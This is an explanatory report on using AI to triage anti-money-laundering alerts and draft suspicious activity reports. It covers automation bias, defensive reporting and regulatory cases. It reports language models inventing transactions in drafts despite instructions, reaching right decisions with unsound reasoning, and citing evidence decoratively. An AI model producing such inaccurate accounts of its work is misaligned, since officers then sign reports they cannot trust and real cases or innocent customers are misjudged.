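An analyst who always agreed with the software would be right 90% of the time overall and 99.4% of the time on closures, but only 32% of the time on escalations. Harmless alerts outnumber real cases by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among the harmless alerts produces more escalations than all the real cases do.

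By the overall figure, this software would do five points worse than the analyst who closes every alert unread.

The 50 wrong closures are a tenth of all the activity that merited a report, but they are hard to find because only one in 172 closure recommendations is wrong. An analyst who carefully checked 100 closures chosen at random would have a better than even chance of finding no mistakes, and could reasonably conclude that checking them was a waste of time. Automatic closure, which a later section discusses, is attractive to banks because 99.4% of closure recommendations are correct.

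Tarn Bank could lower the cut-off. If the software then caught 95% of the 500 real cases but wrongly escalated 20% of the harmless ones, it would recommend 2,375 escalations. The bank would find 25 more real cases but have to investigate 950 more harmless ones. Managers have to decide whether that is worthwhile, but the analyst sees the result of their decision as a recommendation about one customer.

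### Case summaries and draft reports

Language models can assemble the evidence as well as score it. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) describes tools that organise transactions, customer profiles and outside information into summaries, build timelines, identify relationships among people and companies, and draft case narratives.

A draft can misstate facts or omit them. An officer can catch a false amount by comparing the draft with the transaction list. An omission is harder to catch because nothing in the draft shows that a fact is missing. Suppose the investigator noted that the café owner called the £48,000 a refund and offered to send the agreement. If the draft includes only "the customer did not provide documents", that sentence and every date and amount could be correct, yet the draft could still mislead the officer by leaving out the owner's explanation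 and offer.

*DeepFaith* (2026), a paper in the neighbouring field of cybersecurity, cites work by Kramer and colleagues in which fully automatic summaries of security incidents often omitted key details and introduced factual errors. Summaries made with human involvement were more reliable.

*Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) proposes that a draft may call a transaction suspicious only if that transaction's SHAP value exceeds a set threshold. This would stop a language model from inventing reasons that played no part in the score, but it wouldn't correct the score itself. If the café's score were wrong because the model had no input for the refund agreement, the officer would still receive an explanation based on the wrong score.

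### A triage system that tests its reasons

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, designed a system to make a language model's recommendation easier to check. For each alert, it works as follows:

1. Search software collects a bundle of evidence, including the alert, the transactions, the customer's profile, the bank's policies and similar past cases. Every item has an identifier.
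2. The language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. It must cite items from the bundle in every paragraph of its reasons, and must list contradicting or missing evidence separately.
3. A verifier checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them. If it finds an error, it returns a specific correction and the model writes the record again.
4. The model proposes small changes to the facts that should reverse the recommendation. For the café, one change might be that the £46,500 stayed in the account. A rules engine or a simpler scoring model tests whether the change affects the outcome, and the language model runs again on the altered facts to see whether its reasons change to match.
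5. The system also removes an important piece of evidence and reruns the model. If the model still relies on the missing item, its citation was decorative.

The software gives the reviewer its recommendation, the cited reasons, the unknowns, suggested next steps and the changes that would have reversed the outcome. These changes are probably the most useful part for an officer deciding whether to disagree, because they give her something specific to look for in the file.

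The researchers compared the full system with simpler methods on artificial data:

| Method | Escalations that were right | Suspicious alerts caught | Sentences backed by the cited evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 18% | 78% | – |
| Decision trees on account statistics | 42% | 66% | – |
| Model of the payment network | 46% | 71% | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 54% |
| Language model with evidence search | 49% | 73% | 83% |
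| Full system | 53% | 75% | 88% |

The language model alone did worse than the older machine-learning methods. Giving it evidence to cite produced most of the improvement, and the later checks added a little more. Errors in numbers fell from 11% to 3%. But the full system still missed a quarter of the suspicious alerts, slightly more than the simple rules did, and nearly half of its escalations were wrong.

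A smaller share of the system's escalations would probably be correct at a bank than in the test. If 17% of the test alerts were suspicious, as in SynthAML, the full system wrongly escalated about 14% of the harmless ones. At Tarn Bank, the same error rates would produce 375 correct escalations, 125 missed cases and about 1,290 wrong escalations. Only 22% of the escalations would be correct, compared with 53% in the test.

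There are also doubts about the data. Torres and colleagues used mainly SynthAML and AMLSim, a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among ordinary payments, and published one set of pooled results. SynthAML covers only private customers and has no customer files and no field for the other party to a payment, so they had to write the policy documents and generate the past case notes. Jensen and colleagues' best model reached only 64% on SynthAML, on a scale where guessing scores 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the much stronger baselines in the table. Better tuning may explain some of the difference, but AMLSim's planted patterns may also have been easier to find.

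The checks count a sentence as backed by evidence if the cited item contains the sentence's names and figures, so a sentence that gives the correct £48,000 but is misleading about it can pass. In the reversal test, the system relies on another model's verdict, and both could make the same mistake. No experienced investigators reviewed the reasons. Torres and colleagues recommend running the system silently on a bank's own past alerts before anyone relies on it.

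### Co-Investigator AI

The triage system does not draft the report. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for that stage, which the team built after finding that they couldn't simply give a case to a language model. In their trials, models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 wrote coherent drafts for simple cases. For complicated cases, the models invented interactions and transactions even when told to add nothing, and correcting the drafts used up the time saved. Those models are more than two years old, so the result is weak evidence of how often current ones invent facts.

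Co-Investigator AI divides the work among several agents, programs that each use AI for one task:

1. Software converts the alert, transactions and customer records into structured summaries. A separate model masks sensitive details before they go to an outside language model.
2. A detection agent searches for warning signs and estimates which crimes the case might involve.
3. A planning agent chooses specialist agents to examine matters such as payment speed, countries, messages, locations and disputes. Another agent can search news and sanctions lists.
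4. A drafting agent combines the findings into a narrative, with the masked details restored.
5. A validation agent compares the draft with the structured data and the specialists' findings, and flags mismatches for the investigator.
6. The investigator edits the draft, and the system uses her corrections in later versions.

The validation agent can catch a wrong amount, but it works from data the system has already selected. If the café owner's refund agreement is in an email that never entered the system, no agent sees it and the validation agent finds no mismatch. None of the specialist agents is assigned to look for an innocent explanation, so the investigator has to do that, starting from a text written to explain why the customer is suspicious.

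Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper divides these by five and concludes that the drafts were "70% complete on average" and saved investigators around 61% of what it calls significant time. The ratings don't support either claim. Dividing by five would make even a draft with the lowest possible rating 20% complete. The efficiency rating is almost exactly the middle of the scale, and nobody timed the investigators with and without the drafts.

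The paper also doesn't give the number of drafts or count the false statements in them. An officer at Tarn Bank would most want to know the number of false statements, since a draft can be 87% complete (the figure for some crime types) and still contain an invented transaction.

### Current models on alert investigations

In a more recent test from December 2026, L1 AML Bench, 14 leading AI models investigated 79 alerts, doing the job of a first-level analyst. A model passed a case only if it made the right escalation decision and left an accurate record that could justify it. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reported that the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 40% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 37%. With so few cases, the gap between the top two is two or three alerts.

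Bretton AI, the company behind the benchmark, has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *AI agents for financial crime compliance* advertises agents that investigate alerts and draft a full report for review. Poor results for general-purpose models could help it sell a specialised product, though they could also discourage banks from using AI at all.

Across all the models, decisions matched the human analysts' 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. So when a model reached the same decision as the analysts, its reasoning or documentation fell short more than half the time. An officer who later learns that a recommendation was right therefore cannot infer that the reasons she signed were sound.

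The models did worst on complicated cases. On alerts involving ten or more other parties, the average pass rate was 13%. In 24 of the 79 cases, every model failed, so using another of the tested models to check the first would not have corrected those results.

For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions were errors of judgement about the evidence rather than errors in the data. Checking a draft's figures would therefore miss most wrong decisions. Eight models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged harmless activity, which is the opposite of banks' usual defensive reporting.

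The 65% can't be compared directly with the 90% for Tarn Bank's software. The share of harmless alerts strongly affects overall accuracy, and a benchmark may contain a much larger share of difficult cases than an ordinary queue. The benchmark also measures agreement with analysts, who can be wrong.

### Learning from past decisions

Banks rarely know which customers were laundering money, so they train their software on what their staff decided. In Jensen and colleagues' data, the label on each alert records whether Spar Nord reported or dismissed it. *Self-Organising Map Based Framework for Investigating Accounts Suspected of Money Laundering* used data from DNB, Norway's largest financial group, in which "suspicious" meant that the compliance team had investigated the transaction thoroughly. The bank had reported most of these cases, but the data did not include the authorities' decisions.

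*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of insurance claims, counted a case as "laundering" if the insurer had refused the claim and filed a report. Public court records showed no prosecution for money laundering in any of these cases. The customers may still have laundered money, since prosecutions are rare and slow, but a model trained on these cases learns what the insurer found suspicious, which can differ greatly from actual laundering.

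Östman and colleagues, several of whom work at Swedish banks, describe how errors enter the labels. Investigators who see mostly false alerts may flag some out of caution. Others wrongly close a case or bring personal biases to it. Software and staff may also treat a customer as suspicious for dealing with someone who is. These errors go uncorrected because the authorities give little feedback.

Suppose Tarn Bank trains a model on a month of decisions that its analysts made without recommendations. The analysts reported 400 of the 500 cases that merited a report and wrongly closed the other 100. They also reported 300 of the 9,500 cases that did not merit one. A model that copied every decision would score 100% against the bank's records, but it would miss 100 cases that merited a report, and 300 of its 700 escalations would be wrong. A better model that also caught those 100 cases would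 score lower, because each one would be counted as an error when compared with the records.

The effect of these mistakes depends on whether they follow a pattern. If tired analysts closed those 100 cases more or less at random, a model trained on many months of data could partly average out the errors. But if they habitually accepted payments from building firms, because building work explains large sums, the model would give such payments low scores for every customer, even when a careful analyst would have made an exception.

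Launderers who avoid detection also distort the tests that banks use to choose a model. In the simulated payments of *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of criminal payments received a confirmed label, and schemes designed to evade detection were confirmed about half as often as standard ones. A model that was unusually good at finding evasive schemes would therefore gain little in a test that used these labels. Data like SynthAML leave out customers who have never triggered an alert, so a model trained on such data has no examples of laundering that the rules missed.

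Once the software is in use, its own output can become training data. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated this in fraud detection, where companies often train a new model as if the payments flagged by the previous one were confirmed fraud. In the simulation, false alarms accumulated in the data, and the gap in false-alarm rates between groups tended to widen, even after the researchers had intervened to make the model fairer.

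Missed laundering is harder to correct than missed fraud because no customer complains about it. If Tarn Bank's analysts accept all 8,600 closure recommendations each month, the bank will record the 50 missed cases among them as correctly closed. After a year, the data for the next model will contain 600 missed cases that analysts agreed to close.

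## Why reviewers come to agree with the software

Tarn Bank's analysts could accept every recommendation to close an alert without being lazy. People tend to follow advice that is usually right, and they often overlook things that rarely appear. Psychologists have measured both tendencies, mostly in doctors and airport screeners. Analysts and compliance officers also respond to targets and penalties, which can push them towards closing an alert or reporting it.

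### Following wrong advice

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An analyst makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice. She might close the café's alert because the software recommends it, despite good evidence in the file for escalating. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. If the software flagged the £48,000 but not a run of cash deposits the month before, she might never look at the deposits.

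Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), linked automation bias to complacency, which means monitoring a machine too little. People become complacent when they have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. An analyst who is writing up one case while new alerts arrive is in that position.

The clearest experimental estimate comes from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

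| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

Language models can have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9% on average. The other half, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases,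 scored 73.3%. The 11.6-point gap is an average over all six cases, so the gap on the three with errors was probably about twice as large.

Both experiments compared doctors' performance with wrong advice to their performance with right advice, so some of the difference comes from losing useful help. Neither comparison shows how well the doctors would have done without advice.

People can also judge the evidence correctly and still take the wrong action. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave trainee radiologists wrong risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the treatment plan to follow the estimate. An analyst at Tarn Bank might likewise note that the café's payments match a refund but escalate the alert because the software recommends it.

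Disagreeing with the software also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. At a bank, agreeing may take one click, while disagreeing means opening the account and writing down a reason.

More reliable software can make reviewers more likely to accept its mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when advice was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Tarn Bank's closure recommendations are right more than 99% of the time, so an analyst has little reason to doubt the next one.

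### Rejecting good advice

People also reject good advice from software, a tendency that psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

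Their own experiment measured both errors. They asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a military target, showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The cadets were better at judging when to trust the algorithm than a comparison group of 702 members of the public in nine countries. The researchers suspect that military training helped, but they could not prove it. The task was a survey exercise with no lives or jobs at stake, and the cadets volunteered for a little course credit.

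Doctors can reject correct warnings too. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), AI read mammograms first and a radiologist read them second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, but it had flagged the other 13 and the radiologists dismissed the flags. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself.

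Experts sometimes resist wrong advice completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 23% of the time, compared with 63% without the markings. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time in both conditions. This contrasts clearly with the mammography experiment, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because each group provided only 30 ratings per condition.

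The timing of the advice may explain some of the difference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI estimate. They switched sides of a 25% cut-off to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 38 are 7% of all assessments, but the experts gave in to wrong advice at a higher rate than that, because the total includes assessments where the AI was right.

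The choice of participants also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks from their real work. Five of the nine that found it used paid online workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the tasks and wanted to finish quickly. Bank analysts are professionals doing their real job, which should help them resist the bias, but those with long queues also want to finish quickly.

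### When real cases are rare

Reviewers can miss cases even without advice, because most of what they see is harmless. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists later studies that found the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

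In ordinary hospital work, too, reviewers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in daily practice than in the later reading, where cancers made up half the cases.

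Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse review decisions, helps explain why reviewers come to agree with the software. In this theory, each alert gives the analyst an impression of how suspicious it is. Real cases usually seem more suspicious than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity is how well her impressions separate the groups, and her threshold is how suspicious an alert must seem before she escalates it. She can miss more real cases because her sensitivity has fallen or because her threshold has risen.

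Suppose an analyst's impressions of harmless alerts average 0 and those of real cases average 2, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With Tarn Bank's 10,000 alerts, of which 500 merit a report, her threshold would have these effects:

| Threshold | Real cases missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 1,507 | 1,586 |
| 2 | 250 | 216 | 466 |
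| 2.5 | 346 | 59 | 405 |

Raising the reviewer's threshold from 1 to 2.5 removes three-quarters of her mistakes but makes her miss more than four times as many real cases. Her ability to tell real cases from harmless alerts stays the same. If she only wanted to be right as often as possible, 2.5 would be close to ideal, because harmless alerts are so common. A threshold of 1 is best only if missing one real case is as bad as escalating 19 harmless alerts.

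The experiments mostly show this kind of shift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices. The true average may be lower, because the smaller studies reported the biggest shifts, which is often a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished.

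People who learned after every search whether they had been right raised their threshold for reporting a find more than people who received no feedback, presumably because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time without feedback, the threshold instead falls as real examples become rare, and people start to count milder ones.

Bank analysts get almost no feedback on whether a customer was laundering money, so the effect may be weaker for them than in the laboratory. An analyst who rarely sees a real case might even start to find ordinary payments suspicious. But if her software recommends closing 86% of alerts, this constant signal that most are probably harmless could affect her much as feedback would. None of these studies tested this.

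Sorting also changes how common real cases are in each group of alerts. At Tarn Bank they are 5% of all alerts, but 32% of those recommended for escalation and only 0.6% of those recommended for closure. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that when AI sorts mammograms, a radiologist may unconsciously change her threshold because cancers become more common in her list. An analyst who worked only on closures would see fewer real cases, and her threshold may shift in the opposite direction.

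Very rare targets may be the hardest to find. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A bank might see a particular laundering scheme even less often, although real cases of laundering in general are more common.

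### False alarms and tired analysts

Frequent false alarms can make people ignore a warning system, which is one meaning of alarm fatigue. Automation researchers call over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) says false alarms often cause disuse. A senior radiologist who advised the pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* said many colleagues had bad experiences with earlier detection software and might distrust AI as a result. That is one person's impression, and the evidence here is much more limited on alarm fatigue than on rarity.

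Tarn Bank's software could cause both disuse and misuse in the same analyst. About two-thirds of its escalation recommendations concern harmless activity, so she may learn to dismiss them. Its closure recommendations are almost never wrong, so she may learn to accept them without checking. Her override rate, the share of recommendations she rejects, might then look acceptable even though she was closing nearly every alert.

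Fatigue can also mean that the analyst is tired or bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed the missed rare targets mainly to mind wandering. This complicates the threshold explanation, because an analyst who stops paying attention and clicks "close" catches fewer real cases and escalates fewer harmless ones, just like an analyst who has raised her threshold. The bank could not easily use their decisions to tell the two analysts apart.

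Eye-tracking suggests that people also search less thoroughly when threats are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that they look directly at fewer objects and decide faster that a bag is safe. For an analyst, the equivalent would be opening fewer documents before closing an alert.

Time pressure may affect how badly people go wrong more than how often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI estimate about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure, but their estimates in those cases were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

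### Anchoring on a fluent draft

An officer who starts with a finished report faces a different problem, which psychologists call anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first figure or account they receive. If the café's draft begins with "rapid movement of funds inconsistent with the business", the officer may read every later fact as support for that claim. If she had begun with the account history, the same payments might have looked like an odd week for a café.

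Drafts can change what people think as well as what they write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people wrote with help from a chatbot, and both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved towards those the chatbot suggested. Fluent help can also give people a false sense of understanding. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work with language models in which such help made people feel they understood the material well, although they learned the least.

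Confident, well-written text could plausibly make automation bias worse, but the studies in *Augmentation or erosion?* did not test this directly. An officer might also trust a clumsy draft too much if it came from a system with a good record.

Medical notes provide some evidence on how well people correct drafts. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that writes up consultations, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review can therefore remove most errors, although reviewers may still miss omissions. In one simulation, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each note, over five times the 50 seconds Tarn Bank's officer took to sign the café's report.

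Doctors often do not follow an AI's draft. In trials of AI-written replies to patients' messages, they used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026). *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) looked for signs that doctors in real clinics had copied a language model's assessments. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had received the assessments from those of doctors who had not.

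Those doctors had met the patient or were about to, and could form their own impression. Tarn Bank's officer has never met the café owner, so anchoring is likely to be a bigger risk for her, though none of these trials measured it in compliance officers.

### What carries over from medicine and security screening

None of the experiments above tested money-laundering analysts. The six investigators who rated Co-Investigator AI's drafts do more similar work, but their ratings did not measure how many errors they would have caught. In *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, Karataev (2026) gives the opinion that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated intelligence, but does not establish how often analysts do this.

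The effects are probably not the same size in money-laundering review. An analyst reads transactions, documents and notes, and can ask for more, whereas a radiologist searches one image. Doctors can often check a diagnosis later with a biopsy, but an analyst has few chances to find out that she was wrong to agree with the software. She may also be less confident in her own judgment, since she has seldom had it confirmed.

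Bank analysts probably defer to software, as radiologists do. Both review long runs of mostly harmless cases with advice that is usually right. Checking that advice is harder than accepting it, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer more as checking gets harder. But a bank could only guess whether its analysts make wrong decisions as often as Dratsch's radiologists did.

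Banks also differ from hospitals in the consequences a person faces for a mistake. The penalties in banking can make it sensible for an officer to approve a report even when she has no real suspicion.

### Takáts's model of defensive reporting

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, built an economic model of why banks send too many reports. It has one bank, one government and one payment:

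1. The payment is either laundering or legitimate, and neither side knows which.
2. The bank decides whether to pay the cost of checking it. If it checks, it gets a high or low signal of suspicion, which is right more often than not.
3. A bank that has checked decides whether to report, which also costs money. The report can't convey how strong the suspicion was.
4. The government sees whether there is a report and decides how hard to investigate.
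5. If the government prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting a legitimate payment.

The bank reports a payment with a low signal if *p* × *d* × *F* is greater than *c*. The chance that such a payment is laundering is *p*, the chance that the government would uncover the laundering without a report is *d*, the fine is *F* and the cost of reporting is *c*. A large enough fine makes reporting the cheaper choice, however small *p* is.

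Tarn Bank's software can serve as the signal, with "escalate" as high and "close" as low. Suppose that checking an alert costs £10, a report costs £50, and the government would uncover one in ten unreported cases. If those figures stay fixed, the model gives these results:

| Fine for each unreported case | What the bank does | Chance that a reported payment is laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below about £3,800 | Does not check | No reports |
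| About £3,800 to £86,000 | Checks, and reports only the "escalate" alerts | 32% |
| Above about £86,000 | Checks, and reports every alert | 5% |

When fines are highest, the bank reports every alert, so the government learns nothing from a report. In the full model, the government then prosecutes no more laundering than if the bank had never checked, and society also bears the cost of the checks and reports. The best fine is large enough to make the bank check but small enough that it can leave weak cases unreported.

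Drafting software makes this balance harder to achieve. If the software cut the cost of a report to £5, the bank would report everything once the fine exceeded about £8,600. If a report cost less than about £1.30, no fine would make the bank both check its alerts and report selectively. Takáts predicted in 2006 that technology would probably make reporting cheaper and lead to more excessive reporting. He suggested smaller fines and a fee for each report, and said the government could return the fees to the industry in other ways.

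American figures from the period fit the model. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the September 2001 attacks, and Takáts had to assume that the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant.

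Italian evidence is less discouraging. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (2019), Gara, Manaresi and colleagues compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure from supervisors can therefore lead a bank to find more well-founded suspicions as well as report more weak ones. Inspectors can also look at how a bank reached its decisions, whereas the government in Takáts's model sees only whether the bank reported.

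### Pressure to report and pressure to close

The model treats a bank as one decision-maker, but the officer and the analyst face different pressures. People generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. The law largely reverses this for Tarn Bank's officer, because the reporting offences cover only a failure to report.

Reporting can also be less work. If the software has already drafted the report on the café, she can sign it in under a minute. If she decides against reporting, someone has to record the reasons, which FinCEN estimates takes 25 minutes. An officer who is unsure, or who hasn't read the file, therefore has good personal reasons to sign the report.

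Closing an alert is usually the analyst's easiest choice. Suppose Tarn Bank expects her to review 60 alerts in a seven-hour day, and that closing one takes her five minutes while escalating one takes 20. She can escalate eight and still meet the target. The software recommends escalating 14% of alerts, or about eight in 60, so on an average day she has no time to spare. If it recommends escalating 12, she must miss her target, work late or close some alerts she would otherwise have escalated. If she also escalates an alert that the software recommends closing, that takes as long as closing four.

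A target like this makes it more tempting for the analyst to accept the software's recommendation when it suggests closing an alert (automation bias) and to reject it when it suggests escalating one (algorithm aversion). Her manager may see only that she clears her queue on time. If a bank instead criticised analysts for every missed case and never for unnecessary escalations, it would push them in the same direction as the officer.

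The two pressures don't cancel out. If analysts close too many alerts and the officer reports too many, Tarn Bank misses real cases and also files weak reports. The officer can't make up for wrongly closed alerts by signing more readily, because they never reach her.

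## Cases in which review failed

Regulators' penalty orders are the best public record of how alert review fails, because they quote internal memos and sometimes count the reports a firm should have filed. They cover only firms that a regulator chose to investigate, and many are part of settlements, in which the firm has reasons to accept the regulator's account. Often nobody saw the alert, or the person who saw it had too little time, training or information to judge it. Few of these cases began with an analyst who read a file carefully and misjudged it.

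### Alert limits that matched the number of staff

U.S. Bank monitored payments with a commercial program called Searchspace. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank set the program to produce a fixed number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until July 2014. It ran 22 rules and capped the six that produced the most alerts. Managers kept the caps so the bank could employ fewer people. In 2012, the bank had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators, and competitors were hiring them away with better pay.

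The harm a cap on reviews does depends on which alerts the bank drops. Suppose Tarn Bank could review only 7,500 of its 10,000 monthly alerts. If it dropped 2,500 at random, it would miss about 125 of the 500 real cases. If it dropped 2,500 of the 8,600 alerts that its software recommends closing, it would miss about 15, because that group contains only 50 real cases. A bank can estimate how many real cases its cap misses by having investigators examine a sample of the alerts just below the cut-off, a method covered in a later section.

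From 2007, U.S. Bank tested transactions that fell below its alert thresholds. In November 2011, its staff found that an average of 50% of the transactions they had tested over the past year led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). FinCEN's 2020 order against a former executive gives a range of 30% to 80%. Even 30% is far above the 4 reports per 100 alerts in the Bank Policy Institute's survey, so U.S. Bank was discarding alerts that were much more likely to lead to a report than the ones most banks reviewed. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. Instead, the bank stopped the tests in April 2012, and FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests revealed a problem it was not fixing.

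Other settings also suppressed alerts. An account that had produced an alert in the past 90 days could not produce another, even if the first had led to a suspicious activity report. In a sample of three queries, this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. When the bank checked its wire transfers in June 2013, it found that over 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, had triggered alerts, and that it had reviewed fewer than 100.

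The bank later reviewed some of the transactions it had ignored. These look-backs produced more than 24,000 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs on over $700 million of suspicious activity. The limits on alerts accounted for 1,528 of those SARs. Each look-back covered only six months, so the full number of missed cases is unknown but certainly higher. The look-backs yielded about 9 SARs per 100 alerts, far fewer than the tests had. This may be partly because they also covered other gaps in monitoring, but the tests had sampled the alerts nearest the cap, where real cases were presumably most common. Applying the tests' 50% rate to every suppressed alert would therefore overstate the number of missed cases.

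U.S. Bank also rubber-stamped the validation of its monitoring software, Searchspace. The bank's supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had pressed it since 2008 to have the program independently validated. The manager who ran Searchspace wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that he was "not making any representation" that he was validating anything. The colleague read the documents and confirmed that they made sense. The manager explained that an outside review would have cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that the colleague was "sufficient" until regulators forced the bank to pay for one.

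U.S. Bank and its parent company paid US authorities a combined $613 million, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer*.

Review can also fail when a bank lets the alerts through but employs too few people to read them. *FinCEN Assesses Civil Penalty Against CommunityBank of Texas for AML Program Weaknesses* (Money Laundering News, 2021) describes three analysts who struggled to review 100 alerts a day each. In a seven-hour day, that leaves just over four minutes per alert, compared with seven under Tarn Bank's target. CommunityBank paid $7 million to FinCEN and $1 million to the OCC. Outside examiners had approved its programme during the same five years in which FinCEN later found it wilfully deficient. They may have seen that each alert had a decision, which is little evidence of careful review.

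### Backlogs at Coinbase and Block

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, grew faster than its compliance staff. It handled 25 times as many transactions in November 2021 as in January 2020. By the end of 2021, more than 100,000 alerts were waiting for review, many of them months old, according to the New York Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* (2023).

Coinbase hired more than a thousand contractors to "burn through" the queue. Its training did not suit a workforce that large, and it did not properly track who attended. The contracting organisations were supposed to check their own work but did not always do so to Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no way to audit those checks. In April 2022, Coinbase told the regulator that it had cleared the backlog.

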